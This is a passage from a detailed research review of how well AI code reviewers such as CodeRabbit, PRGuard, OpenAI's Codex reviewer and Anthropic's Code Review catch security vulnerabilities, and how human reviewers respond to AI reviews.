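Because of CodeRabbit's usage limits and cost, the researchers tested it on only two of the groups, the 19 incomplete fixes and the 12 vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found. They compared it with PRGuard running on the model DeepSeek v4-pro. CodeRabbit's results on the 19 incomplete fixes can be calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

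| Changes | Reviewer | Blocked | Named the right flaw | Attributable blocks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 31 | CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| All 31 | PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 19 |
| 19 incomplete fixes | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 19 incomplete fixes | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 12 found by PRGuard | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 found by PRGuard | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Of the 31 changes, CodeRabbit blocked slightly more, but PRGuard named more of the actual flaws. PRGuard's lead comes entirely from the 12 vulnerabilities it had found itself. On the other 19 changes, the two reviewers named the same number of flaws, and CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks.

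A version of PRGuard running on GPT-5.5 found the 12, so the group excludes any flaw it couldn't detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the GPT-5.5 version's results on them. The DeepSeek version, which they treat as an independent test, isn't fully independent because it collects the same kinds of code and follows the same steps. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that PRGuard is the better reviewer.

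The 12 are still useful evidence about CodeRabbit. They were real vulnerabilities in widely used software, the researchers demonstrated an attack on each, and nobody had published them, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Six of CodeRabbit's ten blocks on them were for the wrong reason. That share isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers filtered these 12 from about 890 candidates. On the 19 incomplete fixes, only 2 of CodeRabbit's 14 blocks were for the wrong reason.

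### Checks that nobody wrote

Most of the wrong diagnoses involved missing-check flaws. CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked 9 of the 14 changes with such a flaw, but CodeRabbit named the flaw in only 3 of them and PRGuard in all 9. On the other 17 changes, CodeRabbit blocked 15 and named the flaw in 13, while PRGuard blocked 13 and named the flaw in all 13.

Chen and colleagues limit this category to checks that a developer should have added. They exclude checks that the change deletes, because a deletion is visible in the diff. The category would therefore include a new invoice page with no ownership check, but not the invoice change from the first section.

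In the larger test, PRGuard named the flaw in all 37 changes that removed a check, but in only three of the seven patches that left one out. The counts were the same with each model. A developer could reasonably expect a good AI reviewer to notice the invoice change, but should be much less confident that it would notice the flaw in a new page that never had the check.

*ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026) explains why access-control flaws are hard to find. A reviewer can spot an SQL injection by following the user's input through the program to the database query. Access control depends on rules about who may do what, for example to a particular invoice, and these rules may not be written in the code. A reviewer has to infer the rule, perhaps from another page that checks ownership, and then notice that the new page doesn't follow it. The ABSENTIA tool systematically searches whole applications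 for such flaws and found 19 of 30 known ones.

With only 14 cases, the figures of 3 for CodeRabbit and 9 for PRGuard are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are about 8% to 48% for CodeRabbit and 39% to 84% for PRGuard. Nine of the 14 cases are vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found. Judging from the published counts, PRGuard named only one of the other five, and CodeRabbit at most two. PRGuard's threefold lead may therefore not hold for missing-check flaws found by other means.

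### Evidence outside the changed files

CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 flaws that a reviewer could prove from the files in the pull request, but none of the seven that required evidence from other files, including the run identifier. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), though the seven may also have been harder in other ways. Human reviewers seem to have a similar weakness, since Chromium OS reviewers were less likely to catch flaws in changes spread over more directories.

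Letting the reviewer search the whole repository is an obvious remedy. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex agent review seven vulnerable changes twice each, with free access to the rest of the code. For four of the changes, the evidence of the flaw was in an unchanged part of a file that the pull request edited. Codex blocked these changes in six of eight reviews and named three of the four flaws.

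For the other three, the evidence was in code elsewhere that did a similar job but had no direct link to the change. Codex blocked the change in four of the six reviews but didn't name any of the flaws. It could have opened the relevant files, but it had to work out which code to compare. The researchers picked these cases deliberately and had used one to develop PRGuard, so the trial illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure how common it is.

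### How PRGuard looks for evidence

PRGuard tries to find the right code for comparison before it settles on a diagnosis. It works in these steps:

1. A conventional program collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar functions that contain a check. No language model is involved yet, so a model's first guess can't limit what the program collects.
2. A language model describes what the change does and what remains unclear, without proposing a vulnerability.
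3. PRGuard compares this description with a library of 21 flaw patterns, which the researchers wrote from the 14 development cases. A pattern can direct it to fetch more code, such as another page that does the same job. PRGuard also lists places to inspect based only on the change, in case the library has no useful match.
4. The model proposes specific vulnerabilities and explains how an attacker would exploit each one.
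5. In a separate step, the model checks each proposal against the code and confirms, downgrades or rejects it.
6. A fixed rule blocks the change if any proposal is confirmed, comments if the best remaining one is downgraded, and approves otherwise. The model then writes the review but can't alter the verdict.

For a new invoice page, the first or third step might fetch an older page that checks ownership. The model could then cite the older page as evidence that the new one needs the check too.

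PRGuard was run on the 19 incomplete fixes, first with only the diff and then with the full process, to test how much the extra code helped.

| Result out of 19 | GPT-5.5, diff only | GPT-5.5, full | DeepSeek, diff only | DeepSeek, full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 9 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Named the right flaw | 13 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Supported it with evidence | 6 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

The full process helped PRGuard prove flaws much more than find them. It also led to more blocks on 12 missing-check flaws, five from these 19 changes and seven from the patches with one check left out. With the diff alone, PRGuard blocked one of the 12 with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. With the full process, it blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek.

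These comparisons don't show which part of PRGuard produced the gains, because several parts changed at once. The pattern library doesn't seem to have contributed much. Without it, PRGuard gave evidence for 11 flaws using GPT-5.5 and 10 using DeepSeek, almost the same as the full version.

Requiring proof also means that a reviewer can identify a flaw without blocking the change. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard named the flaw in all 37 changes that removed a check but blocked only 26 of them. In the other 11, a developer could learn of the vulnerability from the comments but not from the verdict.

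### False alarms and changing verdicts

If a reviewer blocks many sound changes, some of its blocks on vulnerable changes will be coincidences. PRGuard blocked 5 of the 50 sound changes (10%) with GPT-5.5 and 4 (8%) with DeepSeek. All 50 were complete security patches, so its false alarm rate on everyday changes could be quite different.

The researchers tested CodeRabbit on only six sound changes, and it blocked none. This is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked 39% of sound changes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six. Some of CodeRabbit's wrong diagnoses could therefore come from a general tendency to object.

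Some of PRGuard's verdicts also changed between runs. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on the 44 vulnerable changes based on security patches. With DeepSeek, PRGuard blocked 11 of them (25%) in one run but not the other. With GPT-5.5, this happened for 8 (18%).

PRGuard's diagnoses were more stable than its verdicts. Whether it named the right flaw changed in only three cases with DeepSeek and two with GPT-5.5, so it often found the same flaw both times but blocked the change only once. For a team that relies on the verdict alone, whether some vulnerable changes are blocked depends on chance, and asking for another review could remove a justified block.

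The main results use only the first run of each review. The difference between CodeRabbit's 24 blocks and PRGuard's 22 is small enough that another run could have reversed it.

### Wrong diagnoses in newer and older models

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in October with newer models. They used 265 vulnerabilities from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, and nearly always gave the models the original change that introduced the flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw.

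Of the eight models, Grok 4.6 did best, explaining 78% of the vulnerabilities. Three others explained 74% to 76%, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, explained 32.5%. Progress has been fast. GPT-6 sol explained 76%, up from 56% for the earlier GPT-5.6 sol under the same conditions.

Wrong diagnoses were still the most common failure. In 68% of the misses, the model commented on a file containing the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that another part of the program would later release. All eight models commented on the right file. Four reported that the program failed to release the memory, almost the opposite of the actual problem, and the three GPT models reported a logic error.

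Yang and colleagues also had the models review versions in which the developers had already fixed the vulnerability. The models often still commented on the same files. Counting a comment on the right file as a detection would have produced a false detection in 75% of these reviews.

As with CodeRabbit, flaws that involved more files were harder to diagnose. The models explained 70% of the vulnerabilities whose cause lay in a single file, but only 39% of those involving five or more files. They also did worse on logic errors (52%) than on memory errors (73%). All nine projects are written in C, C++ or Rust, so the test covers few of the web applications where missing ownership checks are common. Each model reviewed each change only once. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the tested models, also graded the results, although a second model agreed with its grades on 97% of the non-empty reviews.

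Studies that ask models whether code is vulnerable find that they sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, but the reported rates differ. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older models and found that 30% of their correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the faulty one as good practice. *DREA* (2026) found flawed explanations in 26% to 55% of correct detections, even though some of the models could explore the repository.

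In contrast, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that human graders gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks 94% of the time. The studies used different code and grading rules, so no single rate applies to all AI reviewers.

### Whether any block helps

Even a block with the wrong diagnosis makes a person look at the code again, but the diagnosis can affect what that person finds. In an experiment with 85 developers, Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli, in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing another reviewer's comment distracts people. When the comment pointed out a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, participants were more likely to find another bug of that kind. The comment didn't affect their chance of finding other kinds.

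A block over the wrong problem may therefore help if that problem resembles the real vulnerability. If CodeRabbit had objected to a missing project check somewhere else in the workflow platform, a developer might then have checked the run lookup. A comment about how a web page handles a secret gives them little reason to check it.

The vacation-days experiment by Braz and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often a second look finds a missed flaw. A warning helped 46% of the people who had missed the SQL injection find it, but only 13% of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. Of CodeRabbit's eight blocks for the wrong reason, six involved missing-check flaws. If developers found those at the 13% rate and the other two at the 46% rate, they would catch about two of the eight. The real number could be lower, because the experiment's warning, unlike CodeRabbit's blocks, didn't direct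 anyone to the wrong problem.

The reply also holds only if the block leads someone to review the whole change again. An author who wants to merge quickly may fix only what the comment describes. If the comment is clearly wrong, a colleague may dismiss the block and trust the next one less.

Sometimes no one but the author reviews a change. CodeRabbit's Autofix feature writes fixes for the tool's own findings. According to CodeRabbit's documentation, a team can also turn on Automatic Approvals, which are off by default. CodeRabbit then approves a change once the author has dealt with its findings and the change meets the team's other conditions, and this approval can count toward the number of approvals GitHub requires. In the run-identifier case, the author could fix the handling of the secret and get an approval without fixing the faulty lookup.

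CodeRabbit reviews the new version before approving it, so it could still catch the vulnerability. But if it missed the vulnerability the first time because the evidence was in another file, it may well miss it again. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested AI reviewers over several rounds of review and found that they performed worse in later rounds and often lost track of defects.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a complete fix. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a function that should reject every quantity below one. The reviewer's comment gives −3 as an example, and the developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. If the next review tests only −3, the problem appears solved.

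A block is therefore most useful when someone other than the author has to review the new version and looks beyond the original comment. CodeRabbit advises in its documentation that teams that need a human review require one through GitHub's branch rules, because CodeRabbit's own settings don't guarantee it.

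## Experiments on people who review with AI help

The earlier calculations allowed for people searching less once an AI has reviewed a change, but no published experiment seems to have measured how many vulnerabilities people miss after an AI reviewer approves it. The closest experiment, from 2024, used ordinary flaws planted in code. Developers who started from an AI's review found no more of them than developers who worked alone.

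### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review small programs containing planted flaws, 48 across 12 programs. Most of the flaws, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. About three in ten made the program behave wrongly, for example by converting a number to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16. The experiment didn't specifically test vulnerabilities.

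The developers wrote 24 reviews without AI help. For another 24, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the last 24, they started from a review that named every planted flaw and nothing else. To imitate a near-perfect future tool, the researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was generated automatically.

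| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues in the review provided (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that drew a comment (total) | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
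| Confidence from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence weren't statistically significant. ChatGPT's help made the final reviews longer, but mostly with minor points. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues developers found without AI help averaged 1.8, and the other issues ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6.

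The equal scores of 50% with and without ChatGPT's reviews are surprising because those reviews named 42% of the planted flaws on average. If the developers had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have found about 71%. If the misses had a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the figure would have been about 61%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that reading ChatGPT's review first biased the developers, who found hardly any planted flaws beyond those it named.

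Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT caught only flaws that the developers would have caught anyway. The experiment is also small, and its results are imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a planted flaw were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to twice the odds. Twice the odds would mean finding 67% of the flaws instead of 50%, so ChatGPT may have helped more than the medians suggest.

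### Attention drawn to the places the AI marked

An AI's comments could lead a reviewer to focus on the marked lines and neglect the rest. Tufano and colleagues found some evidence of this. A typical review covered about as many lines with AI help as without, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines. As a group, those given ChatGPT's review commented on 23% fewer distinct lines than those without AI help.

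This matters most when several people review a change. Two reviewers who work separately may notice different problems, but if both start from the same AI review, they may miss more of the same problems, so the second would add less.

The researchers counted the lines that developers commented on, not the lines they read. A developer could have read the whole program carefully and commented only where the AI had already found a problem. The experiment by Spadini and colleagues is another reason for caution, because seeing a comment about one kind of bug didn't make people miss other kinds. But they saw only one comment, supposedly from another human reviewer, and a list of nine AI comments might have a stronger effect.

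### Acceptance of wrong findings

A reviewer who trusts an AI too much might repeat its false alarms or follow its mistaken verdicts. The developers in the 2024 experiment kept most of ChatGPT's comments, but this doesn't show that they accepted false ones, because nobody had planted errors in the AI's reviews.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, gave paid reviewers critiques written by CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find bugs. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own. Their final critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own critiques. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's.

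A verdict may influence people differently from a list of comments. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine small pull requests, each with GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject it. About half of the participants were professional developers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 |
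|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 67% | 3.41 |
| Recommendation and written comments | 89% | 3.77 |
| The same, plus explanations attached to lines | 77% | 3.99 |

Adding written comments clearly increased agreement, while the other differences in agreement could be due to chance. Participants reported the most trust in the version with the fullest explanations, although they agreed with it less often than with the version that had only comments. Surveys of how much developers trust an AI reviewer may therefore be a poor guide to how often they follow it.

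Every AI recommendation in Gao and colleagues' study matched the project's actual decision, so people who followed the AI also matched that decision. The researchers left wrong recommendations to future work and had no group without AI help. Their results show that reasons make an AI's verdict more persuasive, but not whether people would approve a vulnerable change if the AI recommended it.

One recent experiment used security tasks and found some distrust of AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that one fix came from a person and let them choose again. Most ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. The experiment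 can't show how often people would approve a dangerous fix, because all the fixes passed the relevant tests and participants were asked only to pick the better of two.

### Less searching after a clean review

The most worrying possibility for security is that a person stops looking after seeing that the AI found nothing. Tufano and colleagues nearly tested this by accident. ChatGPT reported no issues in a stopwatch program with four planted flaws, but they didn't analyse those reviews separately.

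Warnings about this effect in code review, including one from OpenAI, therefore rely heavily on research into other kinds of automation. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, uses that research to argue that reviewers may approve plausible code without enough scrutiny. Studies have found that people who supervise an automated system monitor it less closely when it is usually reliable. Code review seems likely to have the same problem, because most changes are sound, so most clean reviews turn out to be right. But nobody knows how large the effect is, and a developer who is personally responsible for a change might behave differently.

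The closest evidence comes from people working with an AI that writes code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%), although the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

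In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than accept the passing checks. They ran an example, for instance, or asked the agent to check its work. But their own tests or questions produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

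An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a long run of sound changes could leave a reviewer poorly prepared for the rare vulnerable one.

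The experiment can't show how much the passing checks reduced people's effort, because no group looked for the same defects without passing checks. Participants were supervising an agent and repairing its code, whereas a code reviewer mainly decides whether to approve someone else's change.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give two groups the same vulnerable change and show only one group an AI approval. If the approval lowered recall from 30% to 10%, the drop used in the earlier calculations, about 62 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The total, about 124 people, is close to the number Iannone and colleagues recruited. Yet in October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cited the 2024 experiment as its controlled evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

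### Whether AI comments free attention for harder questions

AI review could also make people more thorough. If an AI catches the routine mistakes, a human reviewer can spend more time on questions that require knowledge of the company, such as who should be able to open an invoice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also discussed testing and explained things to each other. This difference doesn't show that AI help made people more thorough.

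The complete review in the 2024 experiment offers a better test because it identified all the planted flaws. Developers who received it reported an average of 5.6 other issues. Those without AI help reported an average of 7.7 issues, about two of them planted, which leaves roughly 5.7 others. So the complete review apparently neither freed people to find more problems nor stopped them from looking. This rough calculation from averages suggests that a short, accurate review may displace less human effort than critics fear.

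The AI's comments also take time to check. Developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had the complete review, compared with 12 minutes without AI help. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar slowdown in an experiment at Meta in late 2024. Reviewers who saw code that an AI had written in response to their comments spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code too. Hiding that code from reviewers by default removed the delay.

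Even if AI review saves time, people may use that time to review more changes instead of reading each one more carefully. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in 2025. Projects that adopted it processed human-written pull requests faster, but they also received more pull requests at first, and their maintainers' review workload rose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI for review had at least as much difficulty keeping up as those who did not. Neither study measured missed vulnerabilities, and the results may partly reflect overloaded people being more likely to adopt AI.

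The best evidence for AI help is the CriticGPT experiment, where people wrote more thorough critiques with the AI than without it. But they did so by including bugs CriticGPT had found, not by finding harder ones themselves.

### Reading the code before the AI's review

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code themselves before reading the AI's review. This order should keep their search independent, and the AI could then add anything they missed. This order wouldn't save time, because the person would still do a full review and then have to check the AI's comments.

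The researchers didn't test this order, and none of the other experiments described here compared it with reading the AI's review first. It might also work less well than it sounds, because a developer who knows that an AI will check the code afterwards could read it less carefully the first time. But simply asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved recall in the registration experiment, so small changes to how people review can matter a lot.

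On many teams, reviewers see the AI's comments first, because Copilot often posts them automatically before a colleague opens the change. A team could test the effect of this by hiding the AI's comments on a random half of its changes until the colleague has submitted a review. Comparing the serious problems that colleagues reported in each half would show whether seeing the AI's comments first makes them find fewer on their own.

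## Records of AI reviewers that comment on changes

Companies that run AI reviewers on their own code have published figures on how often the reviewers comment and how often developers act on the comments. Researchers have collected similar figures from public GitHub projects. These records cover far more code than the experiments do, and they come from developers' normal work. But like the figures GitHub tracks for Copilot on live pull requests, they mostly show what happened to the problems an AI reviewer reported, and little about the ones it missed.

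### OpenAI's reviewer on OpenAI's code

By December 2025, OpenAI's Codex reviewer was running automatically on every pull request at the company. Trębacz and colleagues report that it improved with access to more code. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, probably because it could check a possible problem before posting it. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

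OpenAI favored precision over recall in this reviewer because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. When it trains models to write code, it favors recall and accepts over-sensitive automated checks, since no developer has to read each alarm. When the deployed reviewer doesn't comment on a change, this is therefore partly because developers will tolerate only so many comments, and a model might find more problems if OpenAI let it report more.

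The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on code written by people. This suggests that developers found about half of the comments worth acting on. But authors often made the changes with Codex's help, so a change doesn't prove that a person independently agreed with the criticism. In some cases, the same underlying model may have written the code, criticised it and fixed it.

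The figures also leave out the other 64% of Codex's pull requests, which got no comment. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of those contained a flaw.

One test of recall measured how many problems the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computing, using problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even with little computing. Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on other code, and it fell faster as the amount of computing decreased. The test probably overstates recall on both kinds of code, because it could not include flaws that the earlier reviewer missed.

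Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. That would be better evidence than the comment figures, because it concerns problems that got past review. But they give no numbers, and OpenAI's coding tools were changing at the same time. They call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Rules written by the team

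OpenAI's newer figures concern reviews guided by a team's own rules. Srikanth (2026) reports in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. Some problems in these pull requests were hard to see without knowing the project's history. Teams can now write such knowledge into an instruction file, and Codex can cite the relevant rule when it comments.

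In OpenAI's main test, Codex found 98% of the required rule violations when it had the rules, compared with 58.3% without them. For the invoice code, a team could write a rule that every invoice lookup must start from the current user's own invoices, so Codex wouldn't have to guess who should have access.

The 98% covers only problems that someone had already written a rule about. The test also included safe changes, but Srikanth doesn't report how often Codex wrongly flagged them, and warns that broad rules can easily create noise. Srikanth describes Codex as an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests, branch protections and required approvals.

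### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic released its Code Review product in March 2026 after using it internally for months. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of the company's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% once Code Review was reading nearly all of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) and InfoQ (2026) covered the launch, but their figures come from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm the results.

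The share of changes that got "substantive" feedback rose from 16% to 54%, but Anthropic doesn't define "substantive" or separate the AI's comments from people's. Code Review could account for the entire increase even if people were commenting less. It is plausible that they were, because code output per engineer had tripled in a year and Anthropic says code review had become a bottleneck.

Human comments have become sparser in public projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects used in AI research and development. By June 2026, people wrote 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with no sign of AI use, and 36% as many on those written with AI. Yet the share of non-AI pull requests that got a review stayed at about 80%. The data can't show whether AI reviewers contributed to the drop,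 because people with more code to review might also comment less on each line.

Anthropic also reports how often Code Review finds something:

| Size of change | Changes with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |

Small changes draw fewer findings because they contain less code, but they draw more findings per line. An average of 0.5 findings in under 50 lines is more than 10 per thousand lines, while 7.5 findings in over 1,000 lines is fewer than 7.5 per thousand. But Code Review reviews trivial changes only lightly, and the Airbnb tests showed that a model can wrongly dismiss a small change without investigating it. Of the small changes, 69% had no findings, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many of those contained a flaw.

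Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true share could be higher because an engineer who considers a finding wrong may just ignore it. If 10% of findings were wrong and engineers marked one in 12 of those, the reported rate would be about 0.8%. A finding can also be correct but too minor to matter. Even if the precision really is 99%, a reviewer could achieve it by reporting only the most obvious problems.

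The most relevant evidence in Anthropic's account is a single case. An engineer proposed a routine-looking one-line change to a live service, the kind a person might approve after a quick look. Code Review flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication. The engineer fixed it before merging and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem alone.

It isn't clear that the flaw was a vulnerability, though. Broken authentication can let strangers in, but it can also cause an outage by locking everyone out, and Anthropic doesn't specify which would have happened. In a second case, Code Review found a bug next to the code being changed in TrueNAS, a storage system. The bug silently erased the system's stored encryption keys every time it synchronised. Both cases show that the reviewer can find problems a person could easily overlook, but Anthropic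 doesn't report how often it finds them or how often it misses similar ones.

### Replaying changes that caused incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, ran a test that counts misses. According to OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), the company reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review each one as if it were new. It then asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether Codex's feedback would have made a difference, and they said it would have in more than 10 cases, or about 22%.

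All of these changes had already passed code review, so the 22% estimates what Codex would have added to Datadog's existing process. Codex's feedback would not have helped with the other 78% or so of incidents. Judging from the figures, Datadog tested about 50 incidents, so the 95% confidence interval for the 22% is roughly 13% to 35%.

The true benefit could be smaller, because the engineers who read the comments already knew what had gone wrong. A vague warning about a database connection looks more convincing after the database has failed. During the original review, a developer would have read the same warning among others, some of them wrong. Datadog's test didn't measure how many comments Codex would post on changes that caused no incident.

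The incidents also differ from vulnerabilities, many of which cause no visible failure. Still, the result falls within the range of the Airbnb test, where three models caught 17.5% to 52.5% of vulnerabilities that had passed review.

OpenAI published the Datadog result as a customer story, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell the reviewers they describe. Both therefore have a reason to publish only the figures that make their products look good. The figures may still be accurate, and both companies also have a strong interest in keeping vulnerabilities out of their own code. But neither company's account includes a count of the vulnerabilities its reviewer missed, which would be much more informative.

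Companies that use AI reviewers could produce a partial count of the vulnerabilities those reviewers missed. When a company discovers a vulnerability in its code, it could find the change that introduced it and look up what the AI reviewer posted at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have their AI reviewers read nearly every change, so they should have the records they need. The count would leave out vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

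### What counts as an accepted comment

Many reports on AI reviewers use an acceptance rate, the share of comments that developers act on. The rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as acting on a comment.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 public Python projects. It counted a comment as resolved if somebody had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. By this measure, developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can click "resolve" without changing any code, perhaps to clear the comment from the page.

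*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* applied stricter measures to 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. It checked whether a later change addressed each comment and remained when the pull request was merged. It also compared the merged code with the suggested code to measure how often developers adopted the exact kind of fix a reviewer had proposed.

| What counts as acceptance | AI comments | Human comments |
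|---|---:|---:|
| Somebody marks the discussion as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | 55–73% | – |
| The author changes the code (OpenAI's internal figure) | 53% | – |
| A related change is merged without further discussion (*Human-AI Synergy*) | 25% | 48% |
| Code close to the reviewer's suggestion is merged (*Human-AI Synergy*) | 17% | 57% |

The AI figures in the last two rows are much lower than the others, partly because the definitions are stricter. The projects and tools also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the reviewers. The third row compares AI and human reviews of code written by people.

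Each measure both overcounts and undercounts the comments that developers act on. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions that hadn't been marked as resolved and in which a developer had replied to the AI. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment or fixed the problem. *Human-AI Synergy* examined 383 suggestions that developers hadn't adopted. In 24.0% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the warning was useful even though the suggested code wasn't. In another 11.2%, somebody claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change. If that person had also marked the discussion as resolved, the first measure would have counted the comment as accepted.

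Developers are right to reject some comments. In *Human-AI Synergy*, the most common reason for not adopting a suggestion was incorrect code (28.7% of unadopted suggestions). In the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most common reason was that the developer had intended the code to work that way (112 of 470), followed by an incorrect suggestion (67). One developer told the AI that the check it suggested was already there, four lines above.

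But these categories reflect the developers' explanations, which can be wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer warns that a new invoice lookup lets customers read each other's bills, and the developer replies that another part of the program checks ownership. If no such check exists, the study would record the AI's correct warning as a false alarm. This is especially serious for security, because people often assume that the protection is somewhere else.

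Acceptance rates also give every accepted comment the same weight. Of Copilot's resolved comments, 18% concerned code that did the wrong thing and 20% concerned documentation. Codex had the lowest resolution rate, but 88% of its resolved comments concerned code that did the wrong thing. A reviewer could therefore raise its acceptance rate by making more suggestions that are easy to agree with.

Suppose 20 of a team's changes each contain a vulnerability, and two AI reviewers each post 100 comments on the team's changes. The first reviewer comments mostly on documentation and naming, and developers accept 80 of its comments, none of which concerns a vulnerability. Developers accept 40 of the second reviewer's comments, including 12 that each stop a different vulnerability, which gives it a recall of 60%. The first reviewer provides no security oversight, even though its acceptance rate is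 twice as high.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* asked 1,202 developers whether they check that AI comments on the changes they review are valid, and 89% said they do. Checking should reduce the harm from false alarms, but it doesn't protect against vulnerabilities the AI misses, since there is no comment to check.

### Merge rates of changes that only AI reviewed

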